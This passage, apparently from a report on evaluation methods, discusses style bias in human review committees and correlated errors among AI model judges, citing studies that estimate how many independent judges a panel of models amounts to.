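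These experiments can't reveal a shared style bias, because both committees read the same prose. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to the number of references, so that the committees' decisions are consistent but wrong. They add that some variation between committees can be useful, because it may keep one type of paper from being rejected every time.

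The experiments on editing and padding give a better idea of how much style bias would remain in a large human panel. Feld, Goldberg and their colleagues measured average gains over many people, so adding more people of the same kind would not remove the gains.

#### Model panels

Model judges often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how closely judges' errors coincide. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, the panel contains about as much independent information as

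n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three therefore counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5.

A panel whose judges make less correlated errors isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open-weight ones, the panel counted as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs. The three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3%.

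Shared errors can also make a benchmark result look more certain than it is. On samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, a test that treated all ten judges' votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even more overlap in the errors of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with equally correlated errors could raise that to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators' errors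 overlapped less.

The best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on all three sets of language questions. The panel led by 0.2 percentage points on one set, within the margin of error, and trailed by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

These correlations cover all errors, so they don't show how much of the overlap comes from style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' test of confident and hedged papers gives a more direct indication. The average rating from all six model reviewers would favour the confident versions by 0.40 points, almost three times as much as GPT-5.5 alone.

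In a panel, length preferences would partly cancel, because only three of the five judges in Soumik's 2025 tests preferred longer answers. The five length bias scores average +0.18, but GPT-4o alone was closer to zero, at −0.04. Before forming a panel, an organiser could measure each model's bias on pairs of answers with the same content and its accuracy on texts with known flaws, then check whether the panel does better than its best member.
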